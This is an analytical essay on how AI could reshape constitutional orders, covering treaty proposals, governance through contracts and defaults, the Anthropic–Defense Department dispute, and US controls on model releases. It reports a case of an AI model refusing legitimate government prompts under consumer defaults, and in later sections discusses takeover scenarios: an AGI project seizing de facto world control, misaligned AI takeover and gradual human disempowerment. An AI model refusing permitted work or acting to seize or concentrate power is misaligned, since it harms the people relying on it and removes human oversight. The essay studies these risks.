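The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), found that countries almost always write new constitutions in response to a crisis or another exceptional event. His examples include economic and social crisis in America in 1787, defeat in war in Germany and Japan, and the collapse of communist regimes in eastern Europe. Fear of collapse can be enough, as in France in 1958, when de Gaulle obtained a new constitution after a military revolt. Exceptions include Sweden, which adopted a new constitution in 1974 without a crisis.

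Elster's pattern is a problem for MacAskill's timing. The convention is supposed to meet before AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, when the usual cause of foundings may be missing. The panel's announcement would have to frighten governments as much as a military revolt frightened the French. Waiting for a real disaster has its own drawback because, as Elster notes, the conditions that lead people to write constitutions also tend to make them write badly, in haste and anger, when the task requires calm.

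A crisis does not guarantee a founding, either. Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, and in 2011 a council of citizens drafted a new constitution. Two thirds of voters in a 2012 referendum wanted the draft as the basis for the country's constitution, but parliament never adopted it. Most successful foundings follow a crisis, so anyone who counts only those will overestimate how often crises produce foundings.

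International orders have tended to change after major wars. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, along with the end of the Cold War. A state that wins such a war suddenly has far more power than others and can dominate them, withdraw, or try to build an order they will accept. Ikenberry argues that the winner can gain by accepting institutions that limit its own power. Weaker states then have less to fear and more reason to cooperate, and the institutions may keep serving the winner's interests after its advantage has faded.

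Ikenberry's bargain is made after the winner is known, whereas Moorhouse's depends on nobody knowing who will win. For AI, an agreement made before victory looks more plausible than one made after it. If Ikenberry's reasoning carried over to AI, a founding could still occur after one country had pulled ahead. But the winners he describes limit themselves because they expect their power to decline and because ruling by force is costly. A country with superintelligence might expect to stay ahead indefinitely, and could use machines to do work that earlier winners needed willing allies to do.

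The United Nations is partly a precedent for that earlier timing. The main Allied powers negotiated the outline of its charter in 1944, and fifty governments signed it in June 1945, after Germany surrendered but while Japan was still fighting. By then, though, the great powers knew who would be on the winning side. In a research note on how the UN Charter came about, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the veto for the permanent members of the Security Council was close to inevitable. A charter for AI would probably also give the leading powers a special position, because they would have little reason to sign otherwise.

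Peacetime has been less productive. An occasional paper from the Global Governance Forum describes the 1940s as in many ways the high point of cooperation between governments, and notes that the UN Charter's 75th anniversary in 2020 did not lead states to consider serious change. The COVID-19 pandemic, a worldwide emergency that began the same year, did not lead them to do so either.

### A treaty to halt AI, or a charter for what follows

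Several recent proposals call for governments to sign a major treaty on AI, but most aim to stop or slow development and leave the later constitutional order open. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the most detailed example. The institute believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. The draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some leading models of 2025 had already exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with advanced AI chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

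The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a single, globally monitored development project. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues do not say who should rule once those conditions are met. They also reject waiting for a trigger, because researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. If they are right, MacAskill's panel might recognise the threshold only after AI had crossed it.

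A halt could settle more than its drafters intend. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If the council controlled AI development for thirty years, it would strongly influence who builds superintelligence and on what terms. The draft would then meet all four tests for a founding, at least for the governance of AI, although its purpose is to gain time.

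The official steps of late 2026 were far more modest. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that its next round will be in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls the technology AI. Neither statement proposes a charter or limits on development.

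Others asked for more. A few days before the announcement, US Senator Sanders (2026) called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei ranked possible agreements from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing of models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Her warning signs resemble MacAskill's threshold, but they would trigger restraint rather than a convention.

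### How far the case supports a forecast

The evidence better supports a forecast of more AI treaties than one of a founding. Governments have begun to talk, the heads of the leading companies have asked for coordination, and the easier items on Amodei's list resemble arms control agreements that rivals have signed before. A charter that settles who holds power after AGI is a much larger step. Under the bargaining argument, rivals could gain from such a charter if certain assumptions hold, but countries often fail to make agreements that would benefit them all, and nobody has shown how to enforce this one. MacAskill recommends a convention, and he describes the process it would interrupt as gradual.

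An explicit founding is a reasonable forecast only if a crisis, or a widely believed warning of one, comes while neither the United States nor China is clearly ahead, and if change is slow enough for delegates to finish a text. A serious AI incident during a close race could meet these conditions, and drafts written beforehand would then matter a great deal because delegates would have little time. The two governments have agreed to talk about risks, benefits and incidents. The most telling sign that a founding was becoming likely would be if they began to negotiate over the command of automated armies or the division of resources in space.

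## Government by contract and by default setting

Governments have barely begun to discuss a charter for AI, but companies and agencies sign contracts about AI every day. Most of these contracts set prices and delivery dates. A few also set who may make decisions that affect people who never signed them. The internet's naming system is a far-reaching example.

### How contracts came to govern the internet's names

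A small file called the root zone lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the servers that hold the names within it. If a country's domain disappeared from the file, its websites and email addresses would soon stop working almost everywhere. From 1998 a Californian non-profit company, ICANN, managed the system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce. One of these, a contract that paid ICANN nothing, gave the department the right to approve every change to the file, although no treaty had given the United States that authority over other countries' domains.

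ICANN's policy on trademark disputes is an example of how private terms can come to function as public law. ICANN controls something that sellers of .com names cannot do without, its accreditation, and it uses that control to bind their customers as well. Since 1999, sellers have had to make every customer accept a procedure in which a private panel can take away a name registered in bad faith. Registries for dozens of national domains then adopted the policy or a variant of it, although ICANN could not make them. Public bodies have also come to rely on it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, now handles about 6,000 of these disputes a year. A customer who loses can still go to court, but few do.

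Other governments complained for years that one country held the right of approval. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give it up if those who used the system could agree on a replacement that governments would not run. Public working groups spent two years on new bylaws, which allow bodies representing companies, technical experts, users and governments to reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

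ICANN has run the system without a US government contract since 2016. In 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domain, .ru, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. A corporation in California therefore decided whether to cut a country out of the naming system. The 2016 handover followed eighteen years of government by contract. It comes close to passing the four tests for a founding, at least within its narrow field, since it had known authors, a public text and a date.

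### How a default gains authority

The root zone is a default as well. Software that looks up names comes with a list of the standard root servers, and any network operator is free to use a different list. Hardly any do, because their customers would then sometimes reach different websites from everyone else.

Defaults matter because most people keep them. In their 2001 paper, *The Power of Suggestion*, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. They found that 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had the same choices but had to opt in.

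People then build on the default, which makes it hard to change even for those who dislike it. The internet's original address format, fixed in 1981, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement in the 1990s because they expected addresses to run out, yet about half of Google's users still reach it through the old format. Although nobody defends the old limit on principle, the format persists because so much equipment depends on it and no single operator gains much by moving first.

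AI products have defaults of this kind, including the documents in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix this once they heard about it, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to restrict the agency. But for a while, a setting designed for the general public limited what government scientists could do with the tool, and they needed the supplier's help to change it.

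### Who declares that AGI exists

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". For years their agreements provided that Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so someone had to be able to say when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the wording from year to year in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

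Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, according to TechRadar. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to Microsoft (2025), its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its licence for models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so a declaration already mattered less than it had in 2019.

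In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again. Microsoft (2026) says its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is the natural reading. Five months later Greg Brockman said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but neither the licence nor the payments depended on whether he was right.

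For those six months, two companies had a panel with much the same job as the one in MacAskill's proposed convention, which would announce that an intelligence explosion had begun. If a legislature had passed a law that took effect on the arrival of AGI, it might have used the companies' panel instead of creating its own, and a commercial clause would then have set the date for a public rule. No legislature did this. The clause bound only the two companies, and they rewrote it when it no longer suited them, so it had no constitutional effect even though its subject was momentous.

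### The Defense Department and Anthropic's usage policy

The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic was about what the state may do to its own citizens. The fullest account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work, which the court describes as "a purely contractual limit", had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, and could not alter or shut down a deployed copy.

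In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's terms therefore set limits that Congress had not set.

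In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Defense Department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump accused it of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

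The courts have disagreed about the response. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had exceeded the statute it relied on, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not perform certain national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the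 government conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

Anthropic lost the dispute over who decides how the military uses AI because the department could do without it. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power". OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Still, the government did not find Claude easy to give up. It gave the military up to six months to replace Claude, and by April news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Hegseth's ultimatum would have been much less credible if replacing Claude had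 required six years.

Anthropic and the government both tried to set the rules for surveillance by contract, and Congress did not decide the matter either way. If Anthropic had prevailed, a company's terms would have restricted surveillance more than the law does. Hegseth's provision leaves the limit to existing law, but officials in the executive branch usually decide first what the law allows, often in secret.

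Its terms also began to spread. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms. A 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to vouch for the compliance of an AI supplier whose click-through terms it could not negotiate. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a new draft, published for comment in June, that pulled back from this licence.

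### When AI agents write the contracts

People negotiated all these agreements, which limited their number, but AI agents could make millions of small contracts a day. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by whether they emerge unplanned or are designed, and by their permeability, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other. They think we are heading for a large, unplanned and highly permeable one. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise them as they trade, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. One design they consider is an auction in which everyone's agent starts with the same budget.

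In an unplanned agent economy, whichever payment software and identity checks caught on first would largely determine who could trade and on what terms, which would be drift. A designed economy might also be drift if a company released it as an ordinary product.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about dispersed bargaining. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle conflicts over things like noise and pollution by private bargains if bargaining takes little time and money. It usually takes too much of both, which is one reason governments make general rules instead, but Krier expects that with AI agents it will take much less.

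Suppose a drone delivery route is worth $1,500 a month to a company, and the noise costs 400 households $5 each, or $2,000 in total. If the company has the right to fly, the households could pay it to stop and still come out ahead by $500, but that is only $1.25 each, too little to justify the time spent negotiating. AI agents could make the deal for a few cents. If the households had a right to quiet instead, their consent would cost the company more than the route is worth. The drones stop in both cases, but whether the households have to pay depends on a right that the bargain does not create.

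Krier accepts that bargaining needs a framework, and he pictures alignment as nested dolls. The state's laws form the outer layer, companies and associations set terms within the law, and individuals instruct their own agents within those terms. The middle layer could be more powerful than this suggests. If 300 of the 400 households never changed their agent's settings, and the supplier set the default value of quiet at $3, the households would together offer only $1,400 and the drones would keep flying. Thousands of separate bargains would then depend on one company's guess about how much people dislike noise.

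### Whether public law can take the decision back

One objection is that all of this rests on public law. Courts enforce contracts and legislatures can void them, so private terms govern only as long as the state lets them. Several events support this objection. The Defense Department refused to accept Anthropic's terms, and the government has some power over which models companies may release. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm two weeks after California's attorney general wrote to oppose it. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search by paying to be the default on phones and browsers.

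But the Google case took almost five years from the complaint in 2020 to the first order on remedies. If AI development accelerated tenfold, that would be like waiting nearly fifty years, and people would have built many other systems around the default by then. Legal authority can also stop at a border that the contract crosses. And a contract can be legally enforceable without the public having chosen its terms. The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in 1933 that when courts enforce contracts, they use the power of the state to help one party against another. If one company writes the terms for everybody, that power serves the company until a legislature intervenes.

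The legal right to override an AI supplier matters less than whether anyone could still use it. A legislature's power over a supplier could end up like the British monarch's power to refuse a bill, which still exists in law but is unusable in practice.

A legislature's failed attempt to change a company's terms would be much better evidence of the company's power than inaction. A legislature that leaves the terms alone may like them. In 2023 Canada passed a law intended to make large platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users. Parliament could not make Meta carry the news and pay for it. Canadians could manage without news on Facebook. Suppose instead that a company's AI ran hospital schedules and collected taxes. If parliament banned one of the company's terms, repealed the ban within weeks because services were failing, and the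 next government declined to try again, the company's terms would have become part of the constitutional order.

There would probably be earlier signs. The time an agency needed to replace its supplier might grow from six months to several years. Ministers might begin to cite a supplier's terms as the reason they could not act, and officials might draft new statutes to fit those terms. Neither the AGI clause nor Anthropic's usage policy reached that point. ICANN is a closer case. Congress could still pass a law to take back control of the root zone, since ICANN is a Californian company. But organisations in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan run some of the root servers, and network operators everywhere can choose which servers to consult. Congress has never tried to take back control, so it is unknown whether they would follow an American order.

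## De facto control without a charter

The contracts and defaults described so far each moved authority over one service, such as domain names or a military's AI. Control over nearly everything could also move without a charter. This might happen quickly, if the first organisation to build AGI outgrew every government, or slowly, if governments and companies needed people less and less.

### The first AGI project as a world government

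In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI might "organically" become a de facto world government. Someone in the project has to decide what values and instructions to train into the AGI. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say when the instructions are unclear or someone wants to change them. The board then controls the AGI and, through it, the more capable systems it helps to build.

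If AGI sets off a large intelligence explosion, the project will soon have superintelligence while everyone else has much weaker AI. It might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop rivals from building superintelligence. Unless someone restrained the project in time, it could decide what happened to the world next. Whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, would be the project's choice.

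MacAskill and Hadshar think the likelihood of this depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion. Suppose a rival begins its own explosion six months after the leader, roughly the American lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. At twenty times the ordinary pace of progress, the leader gains ten years' worth of technology in those six months. At three times the pace it gains only eighteen months' worth, which might not be enough to dominate anyone. Scale matters because fast progress may not last. If it stopped after five years' worth of technology, the leader would reach that point in three months at the faster pace, and the rival would catch up six months later. Concentration is how far the project can go without outside help, so a project that needs new chips from Taiwan every few months is less concentrated and has to stay on good terms with Taiwan.

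The argument could fail at any step. The board controls the AGI only if the project has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. MacAskill and Hadshar assume this is achievable, and list a takeover by misaligned AI as a separate possibility. Even an obedient AGI has to obey particular people, and a company's rules may not specify whom. The chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Customers may also have some control. Anthropic, for example, could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude that the Defense Department was running.

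The decisive advantage might never come. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves describe a future in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, the wider world feels the effects late, and governments adapt without much trouble. A superintelligence might design a new army quickly, but mining the metal and building the factories would take longer.

Governments might also intervene to stop an AI project from taking control. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its government has far more force and can monitor and seize the company. A government's own project would face threats from other countries, which might go to war or withhold essential chipmaking equipment unless they received the model weights. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten.

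In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a company. Anthropic received an order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was disabling its two most capable models for every customer. But those models were already on the market, whereas an intelligence explosion would take place largely inside a company, on models that officials might know little about.

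If a government seized the project, the world would have different rulers but still no charter. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a private project to end this way, under a government that had set up its controls hastily and without other countries. They propose that several democracies instead run the project from the start under an explicitly interim arrangement. Their more modest forecast is that nobody can rule out de facto control without a charter, because nobody yet knows how fast, sustained and concentrated an intelligence explosion would be.

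Such a takeover could be complete within months, and its leaders might be famous. The document that sets out whose orders the AGI follows might serve as its fundamental text. But if the public thought that document was a technical specification when the board approved it, the takeover would still count as drift, although it would be much faster than the word suggests.

### Gradual disempowerment

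A slower route needs neither an intelligence explosion nor an AI that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also steer them without trying. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending has recently made up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which has encouraged them to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

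As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments need people less. A company whose staff check every decision will lose customers to one that lets AI decide. A country that insists on human officers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't.

The nearest historical parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its revenue from a source like oil. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. It might depend on its citizens even less, because an oil-rich dictator still needs people to staff the police, and AI could do that work.

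Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy democracy would move the problem elsewhere if it protected people from an economy that no longer needed them. The state could protect people's incomes but gain economic power over them in the process. Suppose taxes on wages bring a government $800 billion a year, so that a month-long general strike costs it about $67 billion. AI then takes most of the jobs. The government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, while taxes on wages fall to $50 billion. The same strike now costs the government about $4 billion, and it can stop the strikers' payments whenever it likes.

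Culture and politics interact in much the same way. If citizens fear that AI-made media is manipulating them, they can ask the state to regulate it, but officials then gain power over what people see and hear. If citizens instead make more decisions by direct vote, whoever shapes public opinion has more influence over the state. AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and earn more as a result.

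A country's constitutional order could change without anyone cancelling an election or repealing a bill of rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country whose democratic procedures survive in form but matter less. Its politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is. Other AI systems put the laws into effect. Oversight boards still meet, but they rely on AI to understand what they are overseeing. Voters can dismiss a minister, but the next one will probably consult the same systems. Protest becomes less effective because the police can predict unrest and prevent it. Crime may fall and public services may improve, so many people might see little to object to.

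Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe a worse case, absolute disempowerment, which they think could end in human extinction. In that case, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, people can no longer understand the law without AI, and officials come to treat human judgement as a security risk.

Neither case would have a founding date or an author, and the old constitution might remain in force throughout. This is also drift in Mahoney and Thelen's narrower sense. Unlike on the fast route, people could lose de facto control without any other person gaining it.

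### Whether people would let it happen

In a February 2025 reply on Marginal Revolution, *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. He also saw no reason why AI would not be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. An individual has almost no bargaining power when a whole society unites against him, but societies hardly ever do this except against extreme criminals. Cowen expects AI systems to collude no better, particularly across borders, so he thinks "checks and balances forever" is much more likely.

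His point about collusion does not directly answer Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competition pushes companies and states to replace people even without collusion. If thousands of companies own AI, each may face more pressure to remove slow human checks. Decentralised AI is a better objection to MacAskill and Hadshar, whose argument depends on one project pulling far ahead.

Human ownership of AI systems is more relevant, because owners could live on the profits and keep some influence over companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership gives little lasting protection when technology changes quickly. Its example is England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that power went to other people, and the aristocrats did not starve.

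The claim that states look after people because they need them also has exceptions. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy. Neither exception is conclusive, because pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was democratic before it found oil and still taxes its workers heavily. Still, these cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them, at least for several decades, though nobody has yet seen what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's labour.

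In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raised a more sociological objection. It argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and leave out people's ability to fight back. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Yet people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, a kind of break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

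Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they think intervention is still possible. They use their argument about shifted burdens to argue that obvious remedies could fail. But they say little about strikes, new parties or revolts, and Jedlička is right that these make a smooth decline less likely. Jedlička does not estimate whether opposition would be strong enough to reverse the trend.

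Timing probably matters most, because people lose leverage as AI takes over their work. Early conflict would also make a founding more likely, since most foundings follow a crisis. A slow loss of influence could therefore lead to a constitutional convention if it frightened people while they still had leverage.

### American control over new AI models

In a smaller, present-day case, control in the United States moved from companies to the executive branch. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The director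 of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as a timid step, even gentler than an earlier draft. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), by Kristian Stout, welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but warned that voluntary review could still become de facto gatekeeping. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may be restricted to trusted partners. The government and a few companies could therefore, in theory, keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

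Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in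 a statute.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of giving the public access as it had planned. The administration cleared the broad launch in early July, according to reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, on terms that went beyond the original dispute. According to DW, the company promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its leading models before release, and hoped the arrangement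 would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

The White House says it completed its framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the list of participating companies, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

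Conner, who also wrote the analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that there is a hidden licensing system: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by late June. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

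These events closely fit the definition of drift. Officials used export controls, which Congress had authorised for other purposes, to decide when Americans could use a commercial product. Mahoney and Thelen would call that conversion. The framework then added a new procedure to existing law, which they would call layering. Control over releases moved towards the White House, even though Trump had signed a text that disclaimed any such change.

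### The European comparison

The European Union gave its officials comparable powers by statute. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, one day after the White House says it finished its unpublished framework. The Commission can now evaluate these models, require changes to them, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

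Companies can read the EU AI Act's rules before they build a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas the American test is classified. Companies can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but American export control law exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

The AI Act is ordinary legislation that the EU can amend, so it is not a founding. But it has known authors and a public text, and the Commission gained its powers on a specific date. Americans can also date each step in the US, but they would disagree about which one gave the White House control over releases.

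Written powers may still be weaker in practice. The leading American companies could withdraw from Europe rather than obey, much as Meta blocked news in Canada rather than comply with a law there, but they cannot easily leave the United States. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it would give the Commission little control over an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, even one in Europe.

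### Drift or improvisation

An arrangement has to last to count as drift, and the American one is only six months old. Much of it looks improvised. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that officials seemed to be inventing the rules as they went. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing that no statute authorized, and said in June that the order might come to nothing, like many of Trump's initiatives. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

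Congress's new Democratic majority could also intervene. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party is preparing many AI bills for January 2027. But any bill has to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Until Trump leaves office, Congress may be able to do little more than hold hearings, withhold money, or attach conditions to bills he needs.

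It is also unclear whether Congress would want to undo the system. Conner wants the president to keep a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Tech Policy Press describes a pending bill that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. If Congress passed something similar, it would turn an informal power into a legal one, as the EU did, but it would be ratifying a change the executive had already made.

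The companies' behaviour is better evidence of drift than the order itself. Anthropic has made promises about models it has not yet built, and OpenAI delayed a public launch because officials asked it to. Just Security suggests that the largest developers may prefer this arrangement, since trusted partners gain early access and smaller rivals do not. But companies might be cooperating only because they fear this administration. A change of president would test this. If the next president revoked Trump's order and developers still waited for White House approval before each release, the executive would hold a lasting power that no statute had given it.

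## How unwritten constitutional orders change

If AI developers kept waiting for White House approval after a president had revoked the order requiring it, no court could make them wait. They would wait because of what might happen to them if they didn't. Much of the British constitution, which has never had a single founding text, works this way.

The classic account is by the Oxford lawyer A. V. Dicey, who in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885) separated the rules that courts enforce, which he called law, from the unwritten rules that they do not. If officials collect a tax that Parliament never approved, the taxpayer can sue. If a prime minister loses the confidence of the House of Commons and refuses to resign or call an election, no judge will intervene, although everyone would call the refusal unconstitutional.

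Dicey thought politicians obeyed the unwritten rules because breaking them would soon lead to breaking the law. In his day Parliament had to renew the army's legal basis and the income tax every year, so a government that tried to rule without Parliament would soon have no legal authority to keep an army or collect the tax. Ivor Jennings, a later constitutional lawyer, replied that politicians could break many unwritten rules without being led to break the law, and that they follow those rules because of the political trouble they would otherwise face. The House of Lords, for example, lost its veto after breaking an unwritten rule.

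### How the Lords lost their veto

Until August 1911, the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, could legally reject any bill. By then, it had been using this power more cautiously for about eighty years.

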